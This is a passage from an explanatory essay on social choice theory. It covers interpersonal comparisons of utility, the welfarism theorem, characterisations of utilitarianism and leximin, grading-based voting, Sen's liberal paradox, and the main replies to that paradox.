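| Person 2, rescaled | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Total of rescaled utilities | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0 |

Now y beats x because of an alternative that nobody wants. Arrow himself made this criticism. The criticism is weaker if everyone's scale starts from the same kind of fixed point, such as the worst outcome imaginable for that person, but then somebody has to decide that these worst outcomes are equally bad.

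### Comparing levels or comparing units

Comparing utilities between people removes the impossibility. If utility levels are comparable, society can use *maximin*, which ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person in each, or *leximin*, which breaks ties in maximin by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third-worst-off, and so on. If units of utility are comparable, society can use *utilitarianism*, which ranks states by the sum of utilities.

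The following table shows why each rule needs its own kind of comparison. Each pair of numbers gives the utilities of persons 1 and 2.

| | State x | State y | Higher sum | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 5, 5 | 1, 8 | x, by 10 to 9 | x, by 5 to 1 |
| All utilities squared | 25, 25 | 1, 64 | y, by 65 to 50 | x, by 25 to 1 |
| 10 added to person 1's utilities | 15, 5 | 11, 8 | x, by 20 to 19 | y, by 8 to 5 |

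When only levels are comparable, squaring everyone's utilities is permitted because squaring positive numbers keeps them in the same order. Here it reverses the ranking by sums but not the ranking by minimums. When only units are comparable, adding 10 to one person's utilities is permitted. This leaves the difference between the sums at 1 but changes who is worst off in x.

With the right kind of comparison, all three rules meet Arrow's conditions. They always produce an ordering, follow unanimous preferences, rank x and y using only the utilities in x and y, and have no dictator. Arrow's proof fails because person 1's preference can prevail in one profile without prevailing in every profile with the same disagreement. Under a utilitarian rule, for example, it can prevail when person 1 has 10 units of utility at stake and person 2 has 6, but lose when person 2 has more at stake than person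 1.

### How Independence leads to welfarism

All three rules follow *welfarism*, the view that social states may be compared only by the individual utilities or preferences attached to them. In Sen's framework, this means that a single ordering of lists of utilities determines every social ranking. If (5, 5) is better than (1, 8), then any state that gives two people utilities of 5 and 5 is better than any state that gives them 1 and 8, whatever else is true of the two states.

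Welfarism can be derived from other conditions instead of being assumed directly. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, state the "welfarism theorem": if a social welfare functional accepts every list of utility functions over at least three alternatives, it is welfarist exactly when it satisfies Independence and *Pareto indifference*. Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent between two states if each person has the same utility in both.

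To see why, suppose society prefers x to y at a profile where x gives people the utilities (5, 5) and y gives them (1, 8). Let v and w be two other alternatives, and consider a profile with these utilities:

- x and v: (5, 5)
- y and w: (1, 8)

Society prefers x to y by Independence. It is indifferent between x and v, and between y and w, by Pareto indifference. It therefore prefers v to w by transitivity, and by Independence it does so in every profile where v gives (5, 5) and w gives (1, 8). The ranking therefore doesn't depend on which alternatives give these utilities. If the two pairs overlap, the same argument works in several steps, using a third alternative.

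As seen earlier, Independence alone lets society approve a transfer from Peter to Paul when Peter is rich and Paul is destitute, but reject it when Peter is destitute and Paul is rich. With Pareto indifference, society can treat the two transfers differently only if people's utilities differ in some relevant way. If utility levels can be compared between people, society can distinguish the cases, because Paul's low utility in the first shows that he is badly off. Without such comparisons, the utilities show only that Paul favours each transfer and Peter opposes it, so society has to treat the two alike.

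Arrow's Pareto condition is slightly too weak for the theorem because it applies only when everyone strictly prefers one state to another. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that it leads to a weaker form of welfarism if the social ordering also stays the same when the same number is added to everyone's utilities. Society then strictly prefers one state to another whenever a single ordering of utility lists ranks the first state's list higher. Other features of the states can matter only when their lists tie.

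Blackorby and Bossert defend Pareto indifference with Robert Goodin's principle that one state can be better for society than another only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise, they argue, society might make "empty gestures" that benefit nobody. The principle is persuasive if individual utility captures everything that matters about a state. Someone who thinks rights or fair procedures matter in themselves has a reason to reject it.

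### Which conditions lead to which rule

In the 1970s economists worked out which conditions single out each rule. Most of their results use Independence, Anonymity (the condition from May's theorem, applied to utility functions) and *Strong Pareto*. Strong Pareto combines Pareto indifference with the requirement that society prefer x to y if at least one person's utility is higher in x and nobody's is lower.

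D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that if only units are comparable, utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies these three conditions. They adapted a result by John Milnor on decisions under uncertainty. We can illustrate his argument with the lists (1, 8) and (3, 6), which both add up to 9. Since only units are comparable, we can subtract 1 from person 1's utilities and 6 from person 2's without changing the social ranking. This leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0). These lists differ only in who gets which number, so by Anonymity they tie, and so do the original two. A list with a higher sum, such as (2, 9), must then beat (3, 6), because it is better for both people than (1, 8).

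The proof subtracts different amounts from different people's utilities, which destroys all information about who is better off. The invariance condition that allows this step therefore already builds in utilitarianism's lack of concern for how utility is distributed. Someone who thinks that utility levels are also comparable has no reason to accept the step.

The key condition for leximin is *Hammond equity*, which Peter Hammond introduced in 1976. It requires society to side with the worse-off person when two people disagree about x and y, everyone else is indifferent, and one of the two is worse off than the other in both states. Bosmans and Ooghe report Hammond's result that leximin is the only criterion satisfying Anonymity, Strong Pareto and Hammond equity. Hammond's *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) showed more generally that several standards of equity extend from two-person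 conflicts to all choices if rules compare welfare levels and satisfy Independence.

Hammond equity is demanding. Suppose persons 1 and 2 have utilities of 2 and 3 in x, and 1 and 100 in y. The condition requires society to choose x, although person 1 gains only 1 and person 2 loses 97. But if only utility levels are comparable, the sizes of these gains and losses have no meaning. An increasing function can turn 1, 2, 3 and 100 into 1, 98, 99 and 100, so that person 1 gains 97 and person 2 loses 1, and society must rank x and y the same way in both cases.

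D'Aspremont and Gevers used this fact to derive leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They added *separability*, under which people who are indifferent between all the alternatives do not affect the social ordering, however well off they are. With level comparisons and the three conditions above, society must either always side with the worse-off person in such conflicts or always with the better-off one. The second option leads to *leximax*, which compares the best-off people first. A "minimal equity" condition excludes leximax and leaves only leximin.

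In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), Maskin allowed comparisons of both levels and units, and showed that utilitarianism is then the only rule satisfying Independence, Strong Pareto, Anonymity, separability and *continuity*, which means that small changes in utilities do not cause sudden reversals. Leximin satisfies all of these conditions except continuity. It ranks (3, 3) above (2.9, 10), (2.99, 10) and every later list in that sequence, but below the sequence's limit, (3, 10).

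Of Maskin's conditions, Independence, Strong Pareto and continuity together imply that society ranks states by a continuous function of people's utilities. Separability makes this function a sum with one term per person, and Anonymity makes every term the same function g of that person's utility. Full comparability makes g a straight line. It rules out a sum of square roots, for example, because (1, 1) and (0, 4) tie, but if we add 5 to every utility, (5, 9) ranks above (6, 6). Maskin acknowledged that full comparability is too strong if some utility levels have a special meaning, such as a point below which life is miserable.

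| What is comparable | Conditions besides Independence, Strong Pareto and Anonymity | Only rule left |
|---|---|---|
| Units | None | Utilitarianism |
| Levels | Separability, minimal equity | Leximin |
| Levels and units | Separability, continuity | Utilitarianism |

Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved that, with full comparability and at least three people, any rule satisfying Independence, Strong Pareto, Anonymity and separability must be leximin, leximax or a rule that agrees with utilitarianism whenever the sums of utilities differ. Giving up separability allows compromises, such as a weighted sum that counts the worst-off person's utility twice.

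Utilitarianism and leximin both have consequences that many people reject. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen objects that a utilitarian would give a smaller share of income to someone who gets less utility from it because of a handicap. Leximin, by contrast, lets the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweigh any loss to everyone better off. If utilities can be compared between people, several rules satisfy Arrow's conditions, but choosing among them requires a judgment about equality that goes beyond those conditions.

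### Whether such comparisons have any meaning

Arrow excluded these rules because, like many economists of his time, he thought "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Lionel Robbins had written in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

Sen replies that people make some comparisons with confidence. Few would doubt that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Accepting this does not require an exact scale for everyone's utility, and Sen developed a theory of *partial comparability* for cases between no comparability and full comparability. In the example where person 1 gains 10 from x and person 2 gains 6 from y, suppose we know only that person 2's units are worth between half and one and a half times as much as person 1's. Person 2's gain is then worth between 3 and 9, so x has the higher sum. If person 2's units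 might be worth twice as much, the gain could be worth 12, so either x or y could have the higher sum.

Sen also cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that people can hardly understand other minds without comparing them with their own. This counts against the claim that interpersonal comparisons are meaningless, but two observers could still make different ones.

Arrow softened his position in the 1963 edition of his book. There he discussed "extended sympathy", in which someone judges whether it is better to live as themselves in one social state or as another person in a different state. D'Aspremont and Gevers use such judgments to interpret comparisons of utility levels, but they warn that rational observers may disagree completely about which utility functions to use. If comparisons are matters of opinion, society needs a way to combine people's opinions about them, which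 Sen notes looks like another problem of social choice.

Interpersonal comparisons can also use something other than mental states. Sen argues that people in long-term deprivation may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so their utility can be a poor measure of how badly off they are. John Rawls proposed comparing people's shares of "primary goods", which are useful whatever a person's aims, and Sen proposed comparing their capabilities, what they are able to do and be. The theorems above still apply, since the numbers in a social welfare functional can measure anything.

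Such measures are easier to observe, but they change what the Pareto condition means. If everyone has more primary goods in x but prefers y, a rule that applies the condition to primary goods chooses x, even though Arrow's condition, which applies to preferences, requires ranking y above x.

These methods are better suited to judging policies than to running elections. Sen points out that voting data do not directly show how one person's well-being compares with another's. Asking voters to report their utilities would not solve this, since anyone could increase their influence on the sum by reporting larger numbers.

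### Grades instead of rankings

Grades are another way to use more information than rankings contain, without measuring utility. Each voter gives every alternative a grade from a shared list, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible. The grades are ordered, but the step from good to excellent need not be as large as the step from poor to acceptable.

The simplest rule, *median grading*, ranks alternatives by their middle grade. In this example, the three voters have the same rankings as in Condorcet's profile:

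| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Excellent | Acceptable | Terrible |
| Person 2 | Terrible | Good | Poor |
| Person 3 | Good | Terrible | Excellent |
| Median | Good | Acceptable | Poor |

Pairwise majority voting produces a cycle here, but median grading ranks A first, B second and C third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that for an odd number of people, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they refer to grades instead of rankings. The medians always give an ordering. If everyone gives x a higher grade than y, x has the higher median. The social ranking of x and y depends only on their grades. Nobody is a dictator, because if one person grades A above B and everyone else grades B above A, B has the higher median.

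Median grading produces many ties because there are only a few grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a version with fewer ties, *majority judgment*, in work published in 2007 and 2010. If two alternatives have the same median, the rule removes one median grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ or no grades remain.

Arrow came to accept that his framework had left out the possibility of grading candidates. In a 2012 interview, he described voters who sort candidates into classes such as "very good" and "bad" instead of ranking them, and said that this "changes the nature of voting".

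The method works only if people use the grades in roughly the same way. Suppose person 3 grades generously, so that their "good" means what the others call "poor". Correcting for this leaves person 3's ranking of C, A and B unchanged, but it lowers A's median from good to poor, so B now comes first. Balinski and Laraki insist that voters share a "common language" of grades, though according to the encyclopedia they do not define this precisely. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds for awarding grades may differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

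Median grading therefore also relies on comparisons between people, although it never adds up utilities. It treats one person's "good" as equal to another's, much as maximin treats the same utility level as equal across people. Blackorby and Bossert describe a family of rules that rank states by the utility of whoever occupies a fixed position, such as the worst-off or the best-off. Maximin uses the worst-off position, and median grading applies the same method to grades, using the middle position. A shared list of grades may be easier to agree on than a scale of utility, especially if each grade comes with a description, but voters may still mean different things by the same words.

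## Sen's proof that minimal liberty conflicts with the Pareto principle

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that Weak Pareto, which seems the hardest of Arrow's conditions to question, conflicts with personal liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* mentions a different weakness of the condition, that people sometimes agree by mistake. Two men may both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off because each overestimates his chance of winning. This can happen only when people are unsure what they are choosing, whereas the conflict Sen found arises even when everyone knows exactly what each alternative involves.

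### Personal matters

Sen started from the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you prefer pink walls to white ones, and nothing else in society would change, you should have pink walls even if most people would like yours to be white. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly should also be up to you, whatever the majority prefers.

An alternative here is a complete description of society, including the colour of everyone's walls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the social preference as a planner's judgment about which states are better, and not as the result of a vote. If two states differ only in the colour of your walls, the planner should rank them as you do. Sen expressed this idea in two conditions:

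- *Liberalism.* Each person is decisive, in both directions, over at least one pair of alternatives. If that person prefers x to y, so does society, and if that person prefers y to x, so does society.
- *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people are each decisive, in both directions, over at least one pair of alternatives.

Both conditions are very weak. A real right to choose how you sleep would cover every pair of states that differ only in how you sleep. If society also has ten other yes-or-no matters to settle, there are 1,024 such pairs, and Sen's conditions protect only one of them. Minimal liberalism guarantees even that protection to only two people.

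Protecting only one person would not conflict with Weak Pareto, since even a dictatorship satisfies it.

### The theorem and its proof

**Sen's theorem.** No social decision function satisfies Unrestricted Domain, Weak Pareto and minimal liberalism.

A social decision function only has to produce a social preference that has a best alternative in every finite set. To prove the theorem, we look for a profile and a small set of alternatives where, for each alternative, society prefers another one in the set.

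Suppose person 1 and person 2 are each decisive over a pair of alternatives. The pairs can't be the same, because if both people were decisive over x and y, person 1 could prefer x to y while person 2 preferred y to x, and society would have to rank each above the other. So the two pairs either share one alternative or have none in common.

If they share one, let person 1 be decisive over x and y, and person 2 over x and z. Unrestricted Domain allows this profile:

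- Person 1: x, y, z
- Person 2: y, z, x
- Everyone else: y above z, with x anywhere

Society prefers x to y because person 1 does, and z to x because person 2 does. Everyone prefers y to z, so by Weak Pareto society does too. Its preferences are therefore x P y, y P z and z P x, which leaves no best alternative among the three.

If the pairs have nothing in common, let person 1 be decisive over x and y, and person 2 over z and w. Now consider this profile:

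- Person 1: w, x, y, z
- Person 2: y, z, w, x
- Everyone else: w above x, and y above z, in any order that fits

Society prefers x to y because person 1 does, and z to w because person 2 does. Everyone prefers y to z and w to x, so by the Pareto principle society does too. Society therefore prefers x to y, y to z, z to w and w to x, so none of the four alternatives is best.

Two neighbours with a shared hall could easily have the preferences in the second profile, though it may look artificial. Each would like pink walls at home. Person 1 wants a blue hall and person 2 wants a green one. Each cares more about the hall than about their own walls, and most of all wants the other person's walls not to be pink.

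| State | Person 1's walls | Person 2's walls | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | White | White | Blue |
| x | Pink | White | Green |
| y | White | White | Green |
| z | White | Pink | Blue |

States x and y differ only in person 1's walls, and states z and w differ only in person 2's. Person 1 ranks w first because of its blue hall and z last because of person 2's pink walls and, because of their own walls, prefers x to y. Person 2 ranks y first, x last, and z above w for the same kinds of reasons. These are the orderings used in the proof.

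The proof uses each person's power in only one direction, so Geist (2009), in a presentation also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, states the theorem with a weaker condition. It requires only that one person be decisive for x over y and another for z over w, where x differs from z and y differs from w.

The two people must have the power to raise different alternatives for a cycle to arise. Suppose instead that person 1 can put x above y and person 2 can put x above w. A cycle passes through x only once, so it can use only one of these powers. If it uses person 1's, every other step must come from a unanimous preference. Person 1 would then agree with every step, so person 1's own preferences would form a cycle, which is impossible for an ordering. The same is true of person 2. A society that adopts only these preferences and the unanimous ones therefore never has a cycle.

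### The prude and the book

Sen's example has two people and one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Person 1, a prude, would like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let person 2 read it. Person 2 would enjoy reading the book, but he would rather the prude had to read it.

| Option | Person 1's ranking | Person 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a: person 1 reads it | Second | First |
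| b: person 2 reads it | Third | Second |
| c: nobody reads it | First | Third |

Options a and c differ only in whether person 1 reads the book. That is his own business, and he would rather not read it, so society prefers c to a. Options b and c differ only in whether person 2 reads it. He would like to, so society prefers b to c. Both people prefer a to b, so society prefers a to b by Weak Pareto.

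Society therefore prefers c to a, a to b, and b to c. If it chooses a, the prude has to read a book he doesn't want to read. If it chooses c, person 2 can't read a book he wants to. Option b lets each of them decide about his own reading, but both prefer a to b.

Both men have consistent orderings. The conflict arises because each also has preferences about what the other reads, and Arrow had decided to count such preferences.

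### How Sen's assumptions compare with Arrow's

| | Arrow | Sen |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles the rule must accept | All | All |
| Unanimous strict preferences | Society follows them | Society follows them |
| Social preference | A weak ordering | Any preference that leaves a best alternative in every finite set |
| Independence | Required | Not required |
| Protection for individuals | No dictator | Two people each decisive over a pair |
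| Number of people | Finite | Any number from two up |

Sen assumes more than Arrow in one respect, because minimal liberalism implies Non-Dictatorship, as Geist notes. If person 1 were a dictator, person 2 could not be decisive over any pair, because the social preference would match person 1's whenever they disagreed. Sen's theorem is therefore not just a stronger version of Arrow's. But it assumes much less about the social preference, so most of the ways around Arrow's theorem don't avoid Sen's.

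Under the Borda count, which violates only Independence, a gets 5 points, c gets 4 and b gets 3. Society ranks a first, so the prude has to read the book. Sen's proof never uses Independence, so neither weakening nor dropping it removes the conflict. Minimal liberalism has a similar effect on the protected pairs, though. If the decisive person strictly prefers one alternative in a pair, society can't use anyone's preferences about a third alternative to rank the pair differently.

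Giving up transitivity doesn't help either. Under Sen's 1969 rule, which treats any disagreement as a tie, society prefers a to b and is indifferent about the other two pairs. It can therefore choose a or c, but not b, which is the result when each person decides for himself whether to read the book.

A society could also give up acyclicity and choose separately from each set of options. In Geist's example, when only two options are available, it chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. When all three are available, it chooses a. Every choice between two options then respects Weak Pareto and both people's rights. But when all three are available, the prude still has to read the book, even though he prefers an available option in which nobody reads it. The rule satisfies Sen's conditions only because they apply to pairs.

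We can restate the Pareto principle and minimal liberty as conditions on choices from any menu. Society must not choose an option if everyone prefers another available one, or if someone who is decisive over the two prefers the other. Together, these conditions rule out a, b and c, so society has nothing left to choose. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) state the theorem in terms of choices: with at least two people and more than two alternatives, no social choice function is both Pareto and liberal.

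Black's restriction to single-peaked preferences prevents majority cycles but does not prevent this cycle. Both people's preferences are single-peaked when the options are arranged in the order c, a, b. Sen's value restriction also holds, because nobody ranks a last. A restriction that avoids the liberal paradox has to limit something else, such as the extent of people's preferences about other people's affairs.

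Comparing utilities between people gets around Arrow's theorem but not Sen's. Suppose the prude would lose 1 unit of utility by reading the book, compared with nobody reading it, and person 2 would gain 10. A utilitarian would rank a above c. But if the prude has a right not to read the book, it shouldn't matter how much somebody else would enjoy making him read it. Sen argued in his Nobel lecture that a person's claim over a private matter comes from its being personal, not from how strongly anyone feels about it. The Pareto principle doesn't depend on strength of feeling either, only on whether people agree, so the same cycle appears whatever numbers we attach to the two men's preferences.

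### What Sen concluded

Economists often treat Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement for a good social state. Sen concluded that someone with even mild liberal values may have to give it up in some cases. If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, the result is b. This is not Pareto optimal, because both prefer a. But a planner who replaces b with a takes the book from a man who wants to read it and gives it to one who doesn't.

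The theorem doesn't determine which principle to reject. Someone committed to the Pareto principle could accept the proof and conclude that even minimal liberalism is too strong. The example makes that conclusion hard to accept, but in other cases the shared preference might matter more than the individual's right.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen said that each principle should limit the other, and that the balance should depend partly on the trade-offs people themselves would endorse. This requires information about their political values as well as their desires. For example, the prude and person 2 both prefer a to b, but they might also believe that such a preference is no reason to interfere with what anyone reads. A planner who knows only their orderings of a, b and c can't know whether they believe this.

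In 1970 Sen also suggested that the ultimate guarantee of liberty may lie in "developing individual values that respect each other's personal choice" rather than in a rule. Saari and Petron (2006) quote and develop this remark in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*. Suppose each man in the example cared only about his own reading. Person 1 would then be indifferent between b and c and rank both above a. Person 2 would rank b first and be indifferent between a and c. Society could adopt the ordering b, c, a, which respects both men's rights and their one shared preference, for b over a. But a rule can't give people such values, and Unrestricted Domain requires it to work even when they lack them.

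## Replies to Sen's liberal paradox

Most replies to Sen question either minimal liberalism or the Pareto principle, since no rule can give people more tolerant values. Many critics argue that minimal liberalism misdescribes liberty. Others would let people bargain away their rights, limit the Pareto principle, or keep it and give up whatever conflicts with it.

### Liberty only where nobody objects

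Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham accepted Sen's proof but not his account of liberalism. They argued in 1971 that once a person's choice affects the welfare of others, there is no general presumption in favour of letting that person make it. Because the prude in Sen's example minds what the other man reads, liberalism on their view gives the other man no claim to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and so does not conflict with the Pareto principle.

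In a reply the same year, Sen argued that this version of liberalism adds nothing to the Pareto principle, which already supports letting a person do something they want to do when nobody objects. What is distinctive about liberalism is that it defends a person's choice to read a book, wear a dress or express a view when most people, or even everybody else, object. Hillinger and Lapham's principle protects nobody in such cases. Sen called it an "empty box" and readily agreed that his theorem did not apply to it.

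John Stuart Mill also thought that his liberal principle permitted changes beyond those that everyone prefers. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) formally compares the principle with unanimity. The two can coincide even when people's preferences depend on more than their own interests, but they are likely to differ where the paper's assumptions about how preferences relate to welfare are implausible.

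### Rights as limits on what society may choose

The philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that people have rights over personal matters even when others object, but denied that these rights help to rank social states. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that a social ordering can rank only the options that remain.

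Suppose the two neighbours with a shared hall each choose pink for their own walls. Society then chooses only the colour of the hall. It never has to judge whether pink walls are better than white ones, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. But each neighbour cares more about the other's walls than about their own, and both would prefer white walls in both homes with the hall unchanged. Nozick's view removes the contradiction in the social preference, but it still lets people end up with an outcome they all consider worse than another possible one.

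### Gibbard's shirts

Allan Gibbard found in 1974 that rights can conflict with each other even without the Pareto principle. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. A real right to choose a shirt seems to cover every pair of states that differ only in what that person wears. Suppose person 1 wants to match person 2, and person 2 wants to differ. With person 1's colour first, their rankings might be:

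- Person 1: white–white, blue–blue, white–blue, blue–white
- Person 2: white–blue, blue–white, white–white, blue–blue

| Person with the right | Society must prefer | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | white–white | blue–white |
| 2 | blue–white | blue–blue |
| 1 | blue–blue | white–blue |
| 2 | white–blue | white–white |

The four preferences form a cycle even without the Pareto principle. Gibbard considered a narrower right that applies only when a person's preference is unconditional, as when someone would rather wear white whatever the other person wears. Neither person here has such a preference, so the cycle disappears. But Gibbard proved that even these narrower rights conflict with the Pareto principle.

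### Rights as permitted actions

Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden, and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) responded to such cases differently, by describing rights with a *game form*. A game form lists the actions each person may take and the outcome of every combination of actions, without mentioning preferences. Person 1 can wear white to rule out the two states in which person 1 wears blue, but person 2's choice determines which of the other two states results. The right to choose a shirt is a right to take one of two actions, not a right to match the other person, so both people exercise their rights in full whatever they wear.

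Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, identifies Gibbard's case with the game of matching pennies. The game has no *Nash equilibrium* (a combination of actions in which nobody would want to change only their own), because one of the two people would always rather switch shirts. Peleg does not consider this a paradox. The players can choose at random, or society can change the rules. But changing the rules may also change the rights. If person 2 sees person 1's shirt before choosing, person 2 can always make the shirts differ, which neither person can do when they choose at the same time.

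Gaertner and colleagues used the shirts to argue that Sen's condition can imply a violation of rights where there is none. Suppose person 2 is decisive over white–blue and white–white, neither person knows the other's preferences, and each wants to avoid their worst outcome. Person 1 chooses white, because blue might lead to blue–white. Person 2 also chooses white, because blue might lead to blue–blue. The result is white–white, although person 2 prefers white–blue. On Sen's account, society has overridden person 2's right, even though nobody interfered with either person's choice.

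Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, trace the problem to an assumption about consistent social choice. If white–blue and white–white were the only possible states, person 1 would have to wear white, and person 2, knowing this, would choose blue. Sen's condition requires society to reject white–white in that case, which seems right. But it also requires society to reject white–white whenever other states are possible. They point out that the outcome can change even when preferences do not. If both people are bold and aim for their best outcome, person 1 wears white and person 2 wears blue. A rule based only on preferences cannot produce white–white in one case and white–blue in the other.

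These are good reasons to prefer game forms as a description of what it means to have a right, but Sen did not think game forms settled what rights people should have. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) quotes his 1992 warning that "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'". Somebody still has to decide which actions to permit, and Sen thought that decision would depend on the outcomes.

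Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the issue with a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. The smoker's best outcome is to smoke while the non-smoker leaves, and the worst is not to smoke. The non-smoker most wants clean air, and would rather leave than breathe smoke. If the train company allows smoking, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. If smoking requires the non-smoker's permission, nobody smokes. Both rules make clear what each passenger may do, but the company cannot choose between them without deciding whose interest matters more. They suggest that society should choose the rules by combining people's judgments about rules and outcomes considered together, and identify conditions under which a democratic procedure can do so.

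Pattanaik and Xu add that preferences and motives are hard to leave out completely. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. A game form can forbid a plan such as "dismiss him if he is a Hindu but keep him if he is a Muslim", but the reason for forbidding it is that it reveals the employer's motive. In another of their examples, a new law lets women go out alone, and a husband intends to punish his wife if she does. She stays at home. If she would have stayed anyway, Pattanaik and Xu see a threat to her right but no violation. If she stays only because she fears him, they think he has violated it. The husband and wife act the same way in both cases, so only her preferences can distinguish the cases.

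Game forms do not remove the conflict with the Pareto principle either. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, gave conditions under which it returns, and Peleg derives a simple version from their work. Suppose two people can each veto an alternative that everyone ranks first, and everyone is indifferent between all the others. If both veto it, neither can restore it alone, so neither has a reason to change their action. This is an equilibrium, but everyone considers its outcome worse than the vetoed alternative. Two sensible people could avoid this by talking to each other, but some conflicts are harder to avoid.

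### A copy for each reader

Sen's example had only one copy of the book. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that the two men's choices are not independent, since at most one of them can read it. Pattanaik and Xu think the single copy makes the example look like a planner's decision about who gets a scarce good, whereas liberty is about people making their own decisions.

If each man has his own copy, neither can stop the other from reading. Commentators often call the two men Prude and Lewd. Their rankings might now be:

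- Prude: neither reads, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, both read
- Lewd: both read, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, neither reads

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | Worst for Prude, best for Lewd | Second for both |
| Prude does not read | Third for both | Best for Prude, worst for Lewd |

Whatever the other does, Prude prefers not to read the book and Lewd prefers to read it. If each is free to choose, only Lewd reads, but both would prefer that only Prude read. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best action leads to a result that is worse for both than another possible result. Unlike the people choosing shirts, both men have unconditional preferences about their own reading, so their rights conflict only with the Pareto principle, not with each other. A game form describes this conflict but does not resolve it.

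### Trading rights

An economist's natural response is to let the two men make a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Each would be better off by his own standards. On this view, letting each man choose what he reads produces a bad result only because something has prevented a trade.

Gibbard developed the idea in 1974, arguing that people may use their rights or bargain them away as they see fit. One of his examples, which Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) retells with different names, concerns a marriage. Angelina most wants to marry Edwin, next the judge, and least wants to stay single. Edwin most wants everyone to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. The judge is willing to marry her and has no preference among the three outcomes.

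Angelina can choose to marry the judge instead of staying single, and Edwin can choose to stay single instead of marrying her. If both use these rights, she marries the judge. But she and Edwin would both prefer marrying each other to that outcome, and the judge doesn't mind.

Gibbard's solution is for Edwin to waive his right not to marry Angelina, because if he used it, she would marry the judge, which he likes even less. In general, a person waives a right to x over y if x would lead, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, to something that this person finds no better than y. Gibbard proved that rights with this exception are always compatible with the Pareto principle.

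In Sen's original example, with one copy of the book, this rule makes the prude read it. His right lets him insist that nobody read it. But the other man would then exercise his own right to read it, and the prude would rather read it himself. The rule treats the prude's right as waived based on his ranking of the outcomes, whether or not he has agreed to anything.

Sen doubted that such bargains solve the problem. If each man has his own copy, each gains by breaking the contract once the other has kept it, because Prude would rather leave his copy unread and Lewd would rather read his in secret. To enforce the contract, somebody would have to check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages, and that Lewd had no hidden copy. A society that polices private reading threatens the liberty it is supposed to protect. Sen also questioned whether the men would want to sign. Lewd may enjoy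 the thought of Prude reading the book and still think that what Prude reads is none of his business.

Even when a contract is easy to enforce, a society may have reasons not to allow it. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, describe the owner of a mine who wants her workers to attend a particular church. She and an unemployed worker have these preferences:

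| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Job, no church | Job and church | No job, no church | No job, church |
| Owner | Job and church | No job, church | No job, no church | Job, no church |

If an employment contract can require church attendance, the worker takes the job and goes to church. Suppose instead that his freedom of worship is *inalienable* (he cannot give it up) and that the owner cannot dismiss him without his consent. Once hired, he would stop going to church. The owner expects this and doesn't hire him. The worker then has no job and doesn't go to church, although he and the owner would both prefer that he had the job and went. The right still conflicts with the Pareto principle, and here the right itself prevents a bargain.

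McQuillin and Sugden do not conclude that the right should be for sale. Another of their examples shows why a society might protect people from their own agreements. In Mill's time, an Englishwoman who married lost control of her inheritance to her husband. Mill compared a wife's legal position to that of a slave, even though she had consented to the marriage. Someone who thinks that all rights should be tradable can accept Gibbard's solution, but valuing inalienable rights means accepting that they will sometimes prevent agreements that everybody wants.

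### Limiting the Pareto principle

Sen's preferred response was to limit the Pareto principle. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reports that in 1976 he concluded the principle was unacceptable "as a universal rule", though he also thought there was something central in the idea that a community should not reject what all its members want. He suggested that society should count only the preferences that people themselves want it to count.

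In the one-copy example, both men would rather have the prude read the book than have the other man read it. Suppose the prude does not want society to act on his preference, because he accepts that others may choose their own reading. Without his preference there is no unanimity, so society can respect both men's rights by ranking first the state in which only the other man reads the book, then the one in which nobody does, then the one in which only the prude does. Sen proved that this works generally, provided that the rights do not conflict with each other (as they do in Gibbard's shirt case) and that at least one person respects everybody else's rights in this way.

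This solution requires someone willing to set aside a meddlesome preference. If both men insist that society act on all their preferences, Sen's weaker Pareto principle is the same as the original and the conflict returns. Mapping Ignorance points out that many social problems arise because people object to what others do, from their sex lives to their politics.

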